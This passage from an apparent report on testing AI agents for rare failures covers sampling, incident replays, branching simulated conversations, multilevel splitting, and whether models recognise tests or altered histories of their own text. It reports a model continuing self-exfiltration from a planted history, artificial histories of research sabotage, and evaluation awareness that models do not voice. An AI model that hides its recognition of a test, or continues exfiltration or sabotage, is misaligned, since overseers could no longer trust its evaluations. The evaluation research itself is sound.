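| Where a predictor expects trouble | Finding failures quickly | Misses trouble that the predictor doesn't recognise |
| Where the conversation could have gone differently | Finding failures that the recorded user didn't trigger | Nobody knows how often users would reply that way |
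| Where the model's own runs are getting close to failure | Estimating very low failure rates | Needs a way to measure how close a run is |

### How rare a failure can random sampling find?

Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before their automated audit was likely to miss it. They assumed that the audit always notices a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, each kind may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore the lowest rate $\theta$ for which

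$$
\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10}.
$$

With a sample of about 700,000 items, this gives a threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000. A behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average, so it would rarely appear fewer than ten times by chance. If one example were enough for the audit to detect a new behaviour, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 0.8 per 100,000. Nobody has measured how many examples the audit needs.

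A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is far below either threshold. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, and a tester would need about 200 million conversations to detect the failure by OpenAI's standard. But a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce it about once a day.

#### Should the sample come from the latest traffic?

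Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period of past traffic, which can cover more kinds of use and be less sensitive to seasonal changes. They later compared misbehaviour rates from week to week and concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. The rate for the median category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the categories that varied most did so more between models.

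This is a weak reason to prefer recent traces. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation may not have come from what users asked. Some of it may also be chance. If OpenAI spread its sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations evenly over the seven weeks it covers, each week would have about 27,000. A behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations would then appear about three times a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance.

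A large company can take just as many conversations from a shorter period, but a small one may not have enough. If the kettle shop has 10,000 support conversations a month and uses only the most recent 2,500, its threshold by OpenAI's standard rises from about 0.2% to 0.8%.

### Why incidents seem to fix themselves

Starting just before a known incident is the most direct way to check a repair. If an agent paid a customer twice, the shop can restore the case to just before the second payment and see what the repaired model does.

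As in OpenAI's replays of its own incidents, though, an unchanged model will usually fail less often when rerun, because some of the original failures happened by chance.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 recorded refund cases. Fifty contain something that confuses the model, and it fails in 80% of those. It fails in 4% of the other 950. The shop can expect about 40 failures from the confusing cases and 38 from the rest. If it reruns the same model once from each of these 78 failed cases, it should see about 32 failures in the first group and one or two in the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to about 43% even though nothing was fixed.

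In general, if $f$ is the chance of failure from each recorded case, the expected failure rate when the same model reruns the cases it failed is

$$
\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f]},
$$

where both averages are over all the cases, including those it passed. The result is 100% only if every case that can fail always does.

The tester should therefore rerun the old model from the same restored states as the repaired one. If the repaired model fails in 20 of the 78 cases, its 26% failure rate should be compared with 43%. Rerunning the old model also helps account for faults in the reconstruction. If the restored case lacks the file that caused the original mistake, neither model will repeat the mistake, and the tester won't credit the repair for avoiding it.

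Running the old model ten times from each state would show which incidents are worth keeping. The model would fail about eight times in a typical confusing case and usually not at all in the others. But if the tester uses these reruns to discard cases, the reruns become part of the selection and the same bias returns, so the final comparison needs fresh runs of both models.

Even with the control, the new model has an advantage because all the starts come from the old model's failures. A new model that fails just as often but in different cases will look better. A repair can also cause new mistakes, such as refusing legitimate second payments. To catch these, the tester should add some random cases that the old model handled correctly.

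#### Old failures can run out

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried using old failures to find new ones. They tested agents that steered a simulated car around a track or kept a simulated human body standing. The starts were track shapes and standing poses rather than states from the middle of a run, but choosing among them poses the same problem.

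One of their methods restarted an agent from every situation in which it had failed during training, starting with the most recent. In the standing task, this method found a failure after a median of about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random starts. But for one of the five standing agents, none of the old situations produced a failure, so the testers had to go back to random starts. In the driving task, fewer than 20 old situations were valid for the test, and none produced a crash.

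These agents had learned to handle the particular situations in which they had once failed, but they could still fail in others. A perfect score on old incidents is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Can a predictor find the dangerous moments?

Uesato and colleagues' main method was to train a neural network to predict which starts would lead to failure. The finished standing agent failed only about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train the predictor on, so they used earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. This required no extra episodes because they could reuse records from the agent's training.

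If the predictor were perfect, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the most dangerous start. Because a real predictor makes mistakes, the search instead drew a batch of random starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and then drew a new batch. In the driving task, this found a crash in a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random starts. In the standing task, it took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. The reported reduction was typically 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for standing.

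Estimating how often the agent fails took many more episodes than finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every important way of failing. The researchers chose each start with a probability proportional to the square root of its predicted risk, so a start with four times the risk of another was twice as likely to be chosen. They then reweighted the results to correct for favoring risky starts. In the standing task, this method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random starts needed 510,000.

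The predictor only needs to rank starts correctly, so it can still work if it exaggerates all the risks because it learned from weaker agents. But its ranking may be wrong if the new agent fails in different ways. For example, calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a predictor trained only on GPT-5's mistakes would have had no examples of it.

#### Starts that look safe on the first try

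A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same conversation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

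One safe reply is therefore weak evidence that a start is safe when thousands of users will reach it. Testing single answers can also hide differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate as Llama-3.1-8B on single answers but reached only 63.9% after 10,000 answers.

Some of these harmful answers may be grading errors, since even a very low error rate matters with so many attempts. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of completely safe requests would have at least one false alarm. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

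Angell and colleagues avoided generating 10,000 answers for each request by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then reweighting the answers to estimate how often the original model would misbehave. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it's more useful to developers than to outside testers. The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a tester should try several similar starts before calling a situation safe.

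#### Predicting the worst start in a larger set

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of starts that the tester hasn't sampled. They first measure how likely each request in a small test set is to produce the bad behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests to estimate how risky the worst request would be in a much larger set.

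The extrapolation assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the risk of the worst request. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 conversations, the riskiest 1% fail at least 0.1% of the time and the riskiest 0.1% fail at least 1% of the time. Then $-\log p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or two thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, the risk is about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 conversations and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

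When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a larger search is worthwhile, but it is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, not of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also assume that the larger set contains the same mix of requests as the smaller one, and they didn't test what happens when users change how they use the model.

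Since only the riskiest requests affect the forecast, a tester can stop early on those that seem safe and use the remaining runs on the others. This could also work for starts partway through a conversation, although the experiments used single requests and standing instructions.

#### When the user gets upset

Users' reactions can also point to suspicious moments. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens and then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

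In one conversation, a user asked for a program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, but didn't make clear whether that meant certain cells or entire rows. The assistant didn't ask which, and wrote a program that deleted entire rows. The problem became obvious only when the user ran the program and complained.

Doubling the odds is a small gain compared with Uesato and colleagues' predictor. If 1% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, reading 1,000 conversations in which the user became upset would turn up about 20 violations, compared with 10 in 1,000 ordinary conversations. This method doesn't require anyone to specify the kind of failure in advance, but it is less likely to find failures that users don't mind, such as a scammer getting help with a convincing message.

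Sheahan uses the signal to find problems in past conversations, not to choose starts for a new model. A tester choosing starts has to look further back than the complaint. In the spreadsheet case, a start at the complaint would test whether the new model helps to recover the data. A test of whether it would delete the data in the first place has to start at the original request.

### Where the conversation could have gone differently

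A recording shows only one of the ways in which a conversation could have continued. The agent might have handled every message correctly and still have been one unusual reply away from a mistake. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, present a method for finding such moments, which they call DIVERT. They tested it on the simulated customer service tasks of τ-bench:

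1. The agent has several full conversations with a simulated customer. Before each customer message, the software saves the conversation, the shop's database and everything else it needs to resume.
2. A language model reads a finished conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most, without changing what the customer wants.
3. The model writes three replacements, and the software chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original.
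4. The agent continues from the saved state with the new message. The software can later branch this new conversation in the same way.

In one example, an airline customer wants to cancel a booking but has no proof of insurance. In the original conversation, the agent correctly refers the case to someone else. In the branch, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the booking even though the airline's records show no insurance.

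Restarting uses fewer tokens than running a full conversation. In the airline tasks, a branch used about 3,300 of the agent's tokens on average, compared with about 4,100 for a full run. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, branching also found failures in slightly more tasks with roughly the same number of tokens. Two full runs and four branches per task used 1.0 million tokens and exposed failures in 43 tasks, while six full runs per task used 1.1 million and exposed failures in 40.

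The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time. Each row below uses 12 runs per task and shows the average over airline, retail and telecom tasks.

| Runs per task | Failed runs per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs and 4 restarts, ordinary customer replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with rewritten customer replies | 15.8 | 80 |
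| The same, using the least similar of three rewrites | 16.2 | 81 |

Restarting from well-chosen moments without rewriting the reply exposed failures in fewer tasks than full runs did. The wider coverage came from the rewritten replies, which were written under instructions to challenge the agent, while the full runs used the ordinary simulated customer. Full runs with an equally challenging customer might have found just as many failing tasks, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

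The number of failing tasks is also a better guide than the number of failed runs. If the agent made a fatal mistake before the chosen moment, every branch from there will fail, which raises the number of failed runs without adding new information.

DIVERT doesn't show how often real customers would trigger these failures, because nobody knows how many would write the replacement messages. The replacements seem to stay about as close to the task as ordinary simulated messages. In the airline tasks, a language model judged that 25% of the replacements and 28% of the originals missed the customer's purpose. Both figures are high enough that a tester should read the failed conversations before blaming the agent.

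### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A tester can also estimate a very low failure rate by restarting from runs that have gone partway towards the failure. Statisticians call this multilevel splitting, and *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) cites Kahn and Harris (1951) for the idea.

Suppose a double payment in the shop's simulator requires three events in order. The payment call times out in 10% of episodes. After a timeout, the agent records the refund without checking it 10% of the time. When the customer then asks about the money, the agent sends a duplicate payment 10% of the time. The overall rate of double payments is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$.

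The tester first runs 1,000 episodes from the standard start and saves the states of the roughly 100 that reach a timeout. The next 1,000 episodes start from those states, and about 100 of them produce an unchecked note. The last 1,000 start from the states with an unchecked note, and about 100 end in a double payment. The tester multiplies the three fractions to estimate the probability of a double payment from the standard start.

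If the results at each stage are independent, the typical relative error of this estimate, compared with that of 3,000 full runs, is

$$
\sqrt{3 \times \frac{1 - 0.1}{1000 \times 0.1}} \approx 16\%
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.001}{3000 \times 0.001}} \approx 58\%.
$$

The 3,000 full runs would contain only three double payments on average, and there is about a 1 in 20 chance that they would contain none. Matching the 16% error would take about 37,000 full runs. The staged runs are also shorter, because two thirds of them begin partway through.

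The results won't be fully independent, since about ten runs start from each saved state. If runs from the same state have a correlation of 0.5, the error rises to about 33%. It could be higher if most of the later runs descend from a few early ones, but full runs would be the better choice only if the method lost much more precision.

#### Choosing the stages

Many tasks lack the obvious milestones of the refund example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive version that sets the stages as it goes. It scores each sample by how close it is to the rare event, discards those below a threshold set from the scores so far, and makes varied copies of the rest. The threshold then rises until the samples reach the event.

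This requires a score that rises before the failure happens. Uesato and colleagues decided against such methods because their tests recorded only whether the agent had failed. If every successful run gets the same score, the tester can't tell which ones came close to failing.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the staged approach to two behaviours that are easy to score, very long answers and repetitive answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the longest or most repetitive answers, and makes small changes to them to find prompts that produce even longer or more repetitive ones. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 model calls, and the method needs no access to the model's internals.

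However, Eshra and colleagues' stages lead from one prompt to another, not from one moment of a run to the next. The prompts are also artificial, because a program builds them from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

In the refund example, all the saved states come from the tested model's own runs, so the model can reach each one in the simulator and the tester knows how often it does. If the simulator's customers and payment failures are realistic, the result is an estimate of the rate in real use. Using only the model's own runs also leaves out states that only another system would produce, such as a false note inherited from a less careful model.

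## How can testers tell whether a start is realistic and reachable?

No single check can do it, because people call a start "unrealistic" for at least five different reasons:

1. The state could never arise.
2. The tested system would never get into it.
3. Nobody could succeed from it.
4. The history doesn't fit the environment.
5. The system can tell that somebody constructed it.

A start can have one of these faults without the others. Some make the result meaningless, while others only limit what testers can conclude from it.

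### Five checks on one altered history

Suppose the kettle shop has a recording in which the morning agent handled a refund correctly. It sent the refund at 9:02 and got a timeout. It then checked the payment's status, found that it had not gone through, paid again at 9:04 and wrote "refund sent" in the notes. The tester wants to test how a new model handles a false note, so she deletes the status check and the second payment from the history. The agent now appears to have written the note straight after the timeout. The new model takes over when the customer asks where the money is.

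To check whether this could happen, the tester can carry out the altered steps in a copy of the shop's system. If the software requires a confirmation number to save the note, no real case can reach this state, and no customer will encounter a failure from it. Such a failure might still show that the model's skill is narrow, as with the edited Amidar boards.

To test whether the new model would reach this state by itself, the tester can start it at the timeout 300 times and count how often it writes the note without checking. If it never does, the true rate is probably below 1%, though it may not be zero.

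To show that success is still possible from a given state, testers need one person or model to succeed from it once, in this case by finding the payment missing and paying the customer. In Lan and colleagues' relay tests, the agent that had reached each state showed this by continuing from it. Failures by several models wouldn't prove that success is impossible, because the models might share a weakness.

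Testers can easily create a mismatch between history and environment by accident. If the tester edits the messages but restores the ledger from the end of the original run, the ledger will contain the 9:04 payment, which nobody in the altered history made. The note will then be true, and the test will no longer contain the problem she wanted to study. The same events should produce both the note and the ledger, even if the two contradict each other, as real records can. It is therefore safest to run the altered steps from the beginning.

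Finally, the new model may notice the edit. For example, the agent's other notes may all include a payment reference that this one lacks, or the message numbers may jump from 14 to 17. The tester can ask the model whether anyone has altered the history, but the experiments below show that its answer is hard to interpret.

Testers should repair or discard a start if nobody could succeed from it or if the ledger doesn't fit the history. A start that the model wouldn't reach by itself may still be worth testing.

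### Should a model answer for a history it would never write?

If the new model always checks the status after a timeout, its developer could fairly object that the altered history tests the consequences of a mistake the model doesn't make. A state the model never reaches doesn't affect how often it fails in use.

The history may also influence the model in a way that its own work never would. A model that reads that it has already skipped a check may infer that the check isn't required. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related finding from Anthropic. Once Claude Opus 4 believed that it had begun to copy itself out of a company's systems, it would generally continue. Anthropic saw this as excessive deference to a user who was, in effect, an earlier instance of the same model. If a model continues bad behavior from a history it was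 given, that is therefore weak evidence that it would have started the behavior itself.

The objection holds for forecasts of how often a model will fail when it handles a case alone, but it is weaker in several other situations.

Companies switch models partway through conversations, and the new model may then receive the old one's replies as its own. Testers therefore have good reason to test a model on histories from the models it will replace. If they sample those histories from real switches, the results can also help forecast how the model will behave in switched conversations. The results provide little evidence of how it would handle a history that the tester made up.

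Agents also inherit work from other agents and from people, so a tester who wants to know whether the model notices and reports problems can reasonably use a wider range of histories, including careless and malicious ones. The tester should still present the inherited work as the model would receive it in real use. If the model would normally get a case file with another agent's name on it, the tester shouldn't present that work as the model's own words, because the model might check its own earlier decisions less carefully than another agent's, or more carefully.

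In a large enough service, even a one-in-ten-million failure can happen every day, so testers have good reason to look for severe failures in rare states and to build safeguards against them. To forecast how often those failures will happen, testers still need to estimate how often the model reaches those states, which they could do by restarting the model's own runs in stages. They also need some evidence that a supposedly rare state ever occurs, since anyone can describe a state that doesn't.

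An invented history is realistic only when a tester wants to know how well a model resists attackers who write the beginning of its reply. Some providers let programmers do this, and attackers use it to push models into harmful answers. The tester can invent the text because an attacker would too. When Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, 23 consistently continued text that someone else had started.

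### Why the probability of a prefix is a poor guide

Testers can't reliably screen out unrealistic prefixes by setting a minimum probability under the tested model, because every long text is extremely improbable. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these. If the tokens of an ordinary 1,000-token reply have a typical probability of 82%, the whole reply has a probability of about $10^{-87}$. A garbled 50-token reply, with a typical probability of 5% per token, has a probability of about $10^{-65}$, so any threshold that rejects it would also reject the sensible reply.

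Dividing by length removes this problem. If $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens that the assistant supposedly wrote and $h_t$ is everything before token $t$, the average surprise is

$$
\bar{\ell} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid h_t).
$$

The sum leaves out the customer's messages and the tools' results because the model doesn't choose those. To interpret the number, the tester can compare it with the same figure for replies the model actually wrote in similar situations. If those replies score between 0.1 and 0.4 and the prefix scores 0.9, the model would be unlikely to write that way.

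*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) gives some reason to expect a visible difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five open models read one another's replies to the same 20 prompts and measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. They report that every model was more confident when reading its own replies, with entropy three to four times lower than on other models' replies, although the effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. This could also affect the test results, because a model that is less certain after someone else's text may give more varied replies and so fail at a different rate, even if it never remarks that anything is wrong.

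The average surprise can still be low when the one step that matters is very unlikely. In a history of 1,000 tokens with an average surprise of 0.20, a false note of 15 tokens with a probability of 2% each would raise the average only to about 0.25. The tester learns more by repeatedly restarting the model just before the altered step and counting how often it takes the same action, such as saving the note without a check. Counting exact wording would miss cases where the model phrases the same note differently.

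Low surprise doesn't make a start realistic, because the model might easily have written a sentence about a payment that never happened. A history from an older model may also have high surprise for a new model, even when it is exactly what the new model will inherit. When testing this kind of handover, the tester should compare the history with the older model's real runs.

### Can a model tell a replay from real use?

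OpenAI's replays of real conversations largely avoid the signs that give ordinary tests away. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce replies in real use, in replays and in traditional tests, and used three measures of whether it could recognize the setting or was thinking about it. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished run and labelled it as real use or an evaluation. The other two used GPT-5.2 to search the private reasoning, one for signs that the model thought its alignment was being tested and the other for signs that it was reasoning about how it was overseen.

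| | Labelled as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (research questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

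Across the traditional tests, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs as evaluations. It relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The similar rates for real and replayed conversations are encouraging, but they don't show that a model couldn't tell the two apart. Both sets contain the same kinds of user messages, so a detector that relies mainly on those messages will label about 5% of each, however good the replay is. The detector also judged each run separately, whereas in OpenAI's test of simulated tools, a judge compared a real ending with a simulated one.

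The same model wrote the replies and judged them, so it may have overlooked peculiarities that another model would notice. The replayed conversations also came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, whereas before a launch the new model replies to conversations with an older one. This comparison doesn't show whether the new model would recognise the older model's writing.

The rates in the second column correspond to about 54 cases in real traffic and 21 in the replays, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. The gap matters little for an overall forecast, but it suggests that the replays still differed from real use in some way.

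The table also shows that a model able to recognise a test may not mention it. On SWE-Bench, the detector identified every run, but the monitor never found the model reasoning that it was in an alignment test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

#### Is it the task or the surroundings?

If a model recognises a test, the tester needs to know what gave the test away. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* separates two possible causes. AISI staff summarised tasks from their own use of Claude Code and ran them in the simulated company they use for sabotage tests. They then asked three Claude models to tell these runs from the real ones.

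The models couldn't reliably tell the simulated surroundings from real ones, which suggests that the simulation was convincing. They could still tell the sabotage tests from real use, so the tasks themselves were the main remaining clue. More realistic files or error messages would do little to stop models from recognizing the tests.

A tester who has altered a history can make a similar comparison by saving and reloading an unaltered recording in the same way. If the model objects to that recording too, the edit isn't the cause.

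### Can a model tell that it did not write its own history?

Some models can sometimes tell when somebody else wrote text that is presented as their own. Wang and colleagues call this ability "prefill awareness" and measured it first on trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They avoided serious topics because a model that refuses to continue a harmful text may be objecting to the harm, not recognizing that somebody else wrote it.

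The researchers began with 1,527 questions and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer, written as if the model had produced it. This text was the start of the model's reasoning, the first words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

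Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, reports that somebody inserted some of its earlier text. Resistance means that it returns to its usual preference instead of following the inserted text.

Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their location. It never disowned its genuine text, so a habit of answering "not me" doesn't explain these detections. The wording of the question also mattered, and with the most helpful prompting that the researchers tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing under the standard question.

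#### Resisting a text without recognising it

Detection and resistance often occurred separately. In 28% of cases with a false earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference without detecting the insertion. With a false opening to its answer, it more often did the reverse, detecting the insertion but going along with it in 28% of cases.

Detection and resistance also responded to different changes. When another model rephrased the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, but its resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against its preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance were about 32 times higher, while the odds of detection less than doubled. Asvin G. and Lindsey likewise found that a model's ability to say that someone had inserted text and its greater confidence after its own writing relied on different internal mechanisms.

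The difference between resistance and detection was clearer in a second set of questions, about ethics and topics such as seeking power. For inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its detection fell almost to chance. When it objected, it blamed a leading question or its own earlier mistake. Good behaviour after a bad history can therefore come from a model's ordinary values, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised the test.

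Some of the detections depended on flaws that a tester could remove. Opus 4.5 usually recognised inserted reasoning from a visible marker around it, which the model rarely produces for casual questions. Style was another clue, even though the tested model had written the standard insertions itself, on instruction. When Wang and colleagues showed it five of its own normal answers to imitate, detection nearly disappeared:

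| Inserted text | Standard version | Imitating the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of its reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| First words of its answer | 35% | 0% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

#### Histories of misconduct

Wang and colleagues then ran a continuation evaluation similar to UK AISI's, with 500 artificial histories of serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research. After the model had continued each history, they asked it whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 denied writing the earlier messages in 88% of the histories.

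This is much higher than its rates on trivial preferences, but the comparison has no control for false alarms. Measuring those would require genuine records of Opus 4.5 behaving this badly, which are difficult to obtain. The model may just be reasoning that it would never do such a thing, in which case it would also deny that real misconduct was its own.

Its perfect record on the preference questions can't fill this gap, because false alarm rates depend heavily on the model and the setting. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled most of its own successful runs on SWE-bench coding tasks as not its own.

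#### Hidden tags and successful work

A model can also give the right answer for a reason unrelated to authorship. When Wang and colleagues reloaded some of GPT-5.2's conversations into Inspect, the software added tags to the assistant's messages that the tested model could see but people using Inspect's viewer could not. Opus 4.5 disowned 34% of one set of chats with the tags and 10% without them, and sometimes gave the tags as its reason. The tags made little difference in a larger set of about 436 runs. They appeared to reduce the rate in a set of coding tasks, but that set contained only 47 runs.

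Some models were also more willing to claim work as their own when it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claimed it, and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". If a tester takes the starts from failed runs, the model would disown many of them just because they went badly, and the tester could mistake this bias for the model recognizing that the work isn't its own.

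Models rarely mention tampering without being asked. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in each of 198 ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. But when asked to rate how suspicious a message was, Opus 4.6 gave a replaced message a higher rating than an original one about 80% of the time. A model's failure to mention tampering is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed any.

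### What later studies add

Three other studies from 2026 disagree about how well models recognise their own writing. The most positive, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can tell its own text from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, even from a sentence or two.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found much less. They showed five commercial models short Python programs and asked each whether it had written them. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on its own programs and its accuracy on other models' programs. Scores ranged from 49% to 58%, and guessing gives 50%. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because two thirds of the programs came from other models, so a model could score 67% by always answering "no".

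When the models had to choose their own program from a pair, most tended to pick the longer one. A model that writes long programs therefore seemed to recognise itself, while one that writes short programs did worse than chance. A simple trained classifier could still tell most pairs apart after the researchers removed comments and renamed variables, so the programs contained signs of authorship that the models made little use of.

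*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026) asked 25 models whether a message had come from the model itself, the user or the system. Only seven passed the test, which required a model to claim its own messages at least 10 percentage points more often than it claimed either user or system messages.

The studies used different models, texts and questions, so they don't directly contradict one another. Short programs may also contain fewer clues than a long history full of notes and tool calls. Testers therefore have to measure whether the model they are testing recognises the altered histories they use.

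### How recognition can make a model look safer

Suppose a model continues misconduct from 3% of altered histories, and suppose it recognises 88% of them as somebody else's work. If recognition makes no difference to its behaviour, the 3% also applies when it recognises nothing. But if it always behaves well when it recognises the alteration, all its failures come from the other 12%, and its failure rate there is

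$$
\frac{0.03}{0.12} = 25\%.
$$

The test result alone can't show which is closer to the truth. The higher figure would be especially worrying if the model inherits a convincing history in real use or starts the misconduct itself.

Wang and colleagues write that to pass such a test consistently, a misaligned model would have to tell its own misconduct from a planted history, report the planted misconduct reliably, and never accidentally report its own. The detection rates above don't show that any model can do all this, but even partial recognition could make a model look safer than it is.

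The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the inserted text is very strange, the model may treat the situation as role-play and continue a story that it would never act on in real work. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility about text they rewrote in pirate dialect or baby talk.

#### What testers can do about it

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure prefill awareness before releasing a model, and that testers report detection and resistance separately. They also advise testers to make the inserted text more realistic and to inspect the raw requests the model receives, where hidden tags and inconsistent formatting are visible. For the altered refund history, testers would check the exact text that reaches the new model, not just the conversation on their screen.

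Testers who ask a model whether it wrote a history also need genuine histories from that model as controls, reloaded in the same way as the altered ones. Otherwise, a model that always denies authorship will seem good at spotting altered histories. Barkhordar and Thapa recommend reporting balanced accuracy and comparing the model with simple rules, such as always choosing the longer text. They saw the need for this when an early version of their prompt listed two authors' names in the same order as their programs, and most of the models scored between 86% and 99% by following that order.

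It's better to ask the model about tampering only after it has finished its work. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that somebody might have inserted text, it detected and resisted more of the insertions. But when nobody had tampered with its earlier replies, it also abandoned its previous answer in 12% of cases, up from 1% without the warning.

A tester can check whether recognizing an altered history affects the result by writing that history in two styles, one of which imitates the model's own notes. The facts, the ledger and the customer's question stay the same. If the model detects the alteration less often in the imitation and also makes the duplicate payment to the customer more often, recognition was probably helping it to pass.

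The preference experiments offer a rough version of this comparison. When another model rephrased the insertions, Opus 4.5 detected far more of them but its resistance didn't clearly change, which suggests that recognition had little influence on its answers. When the insertions imitated its normal style, it detected far fewer but its resistance also fell somewhat, so recognition may have had some effect. Both results concern harmless preferences, and recognition could matter much more in tests of behavior that a model would conceal.
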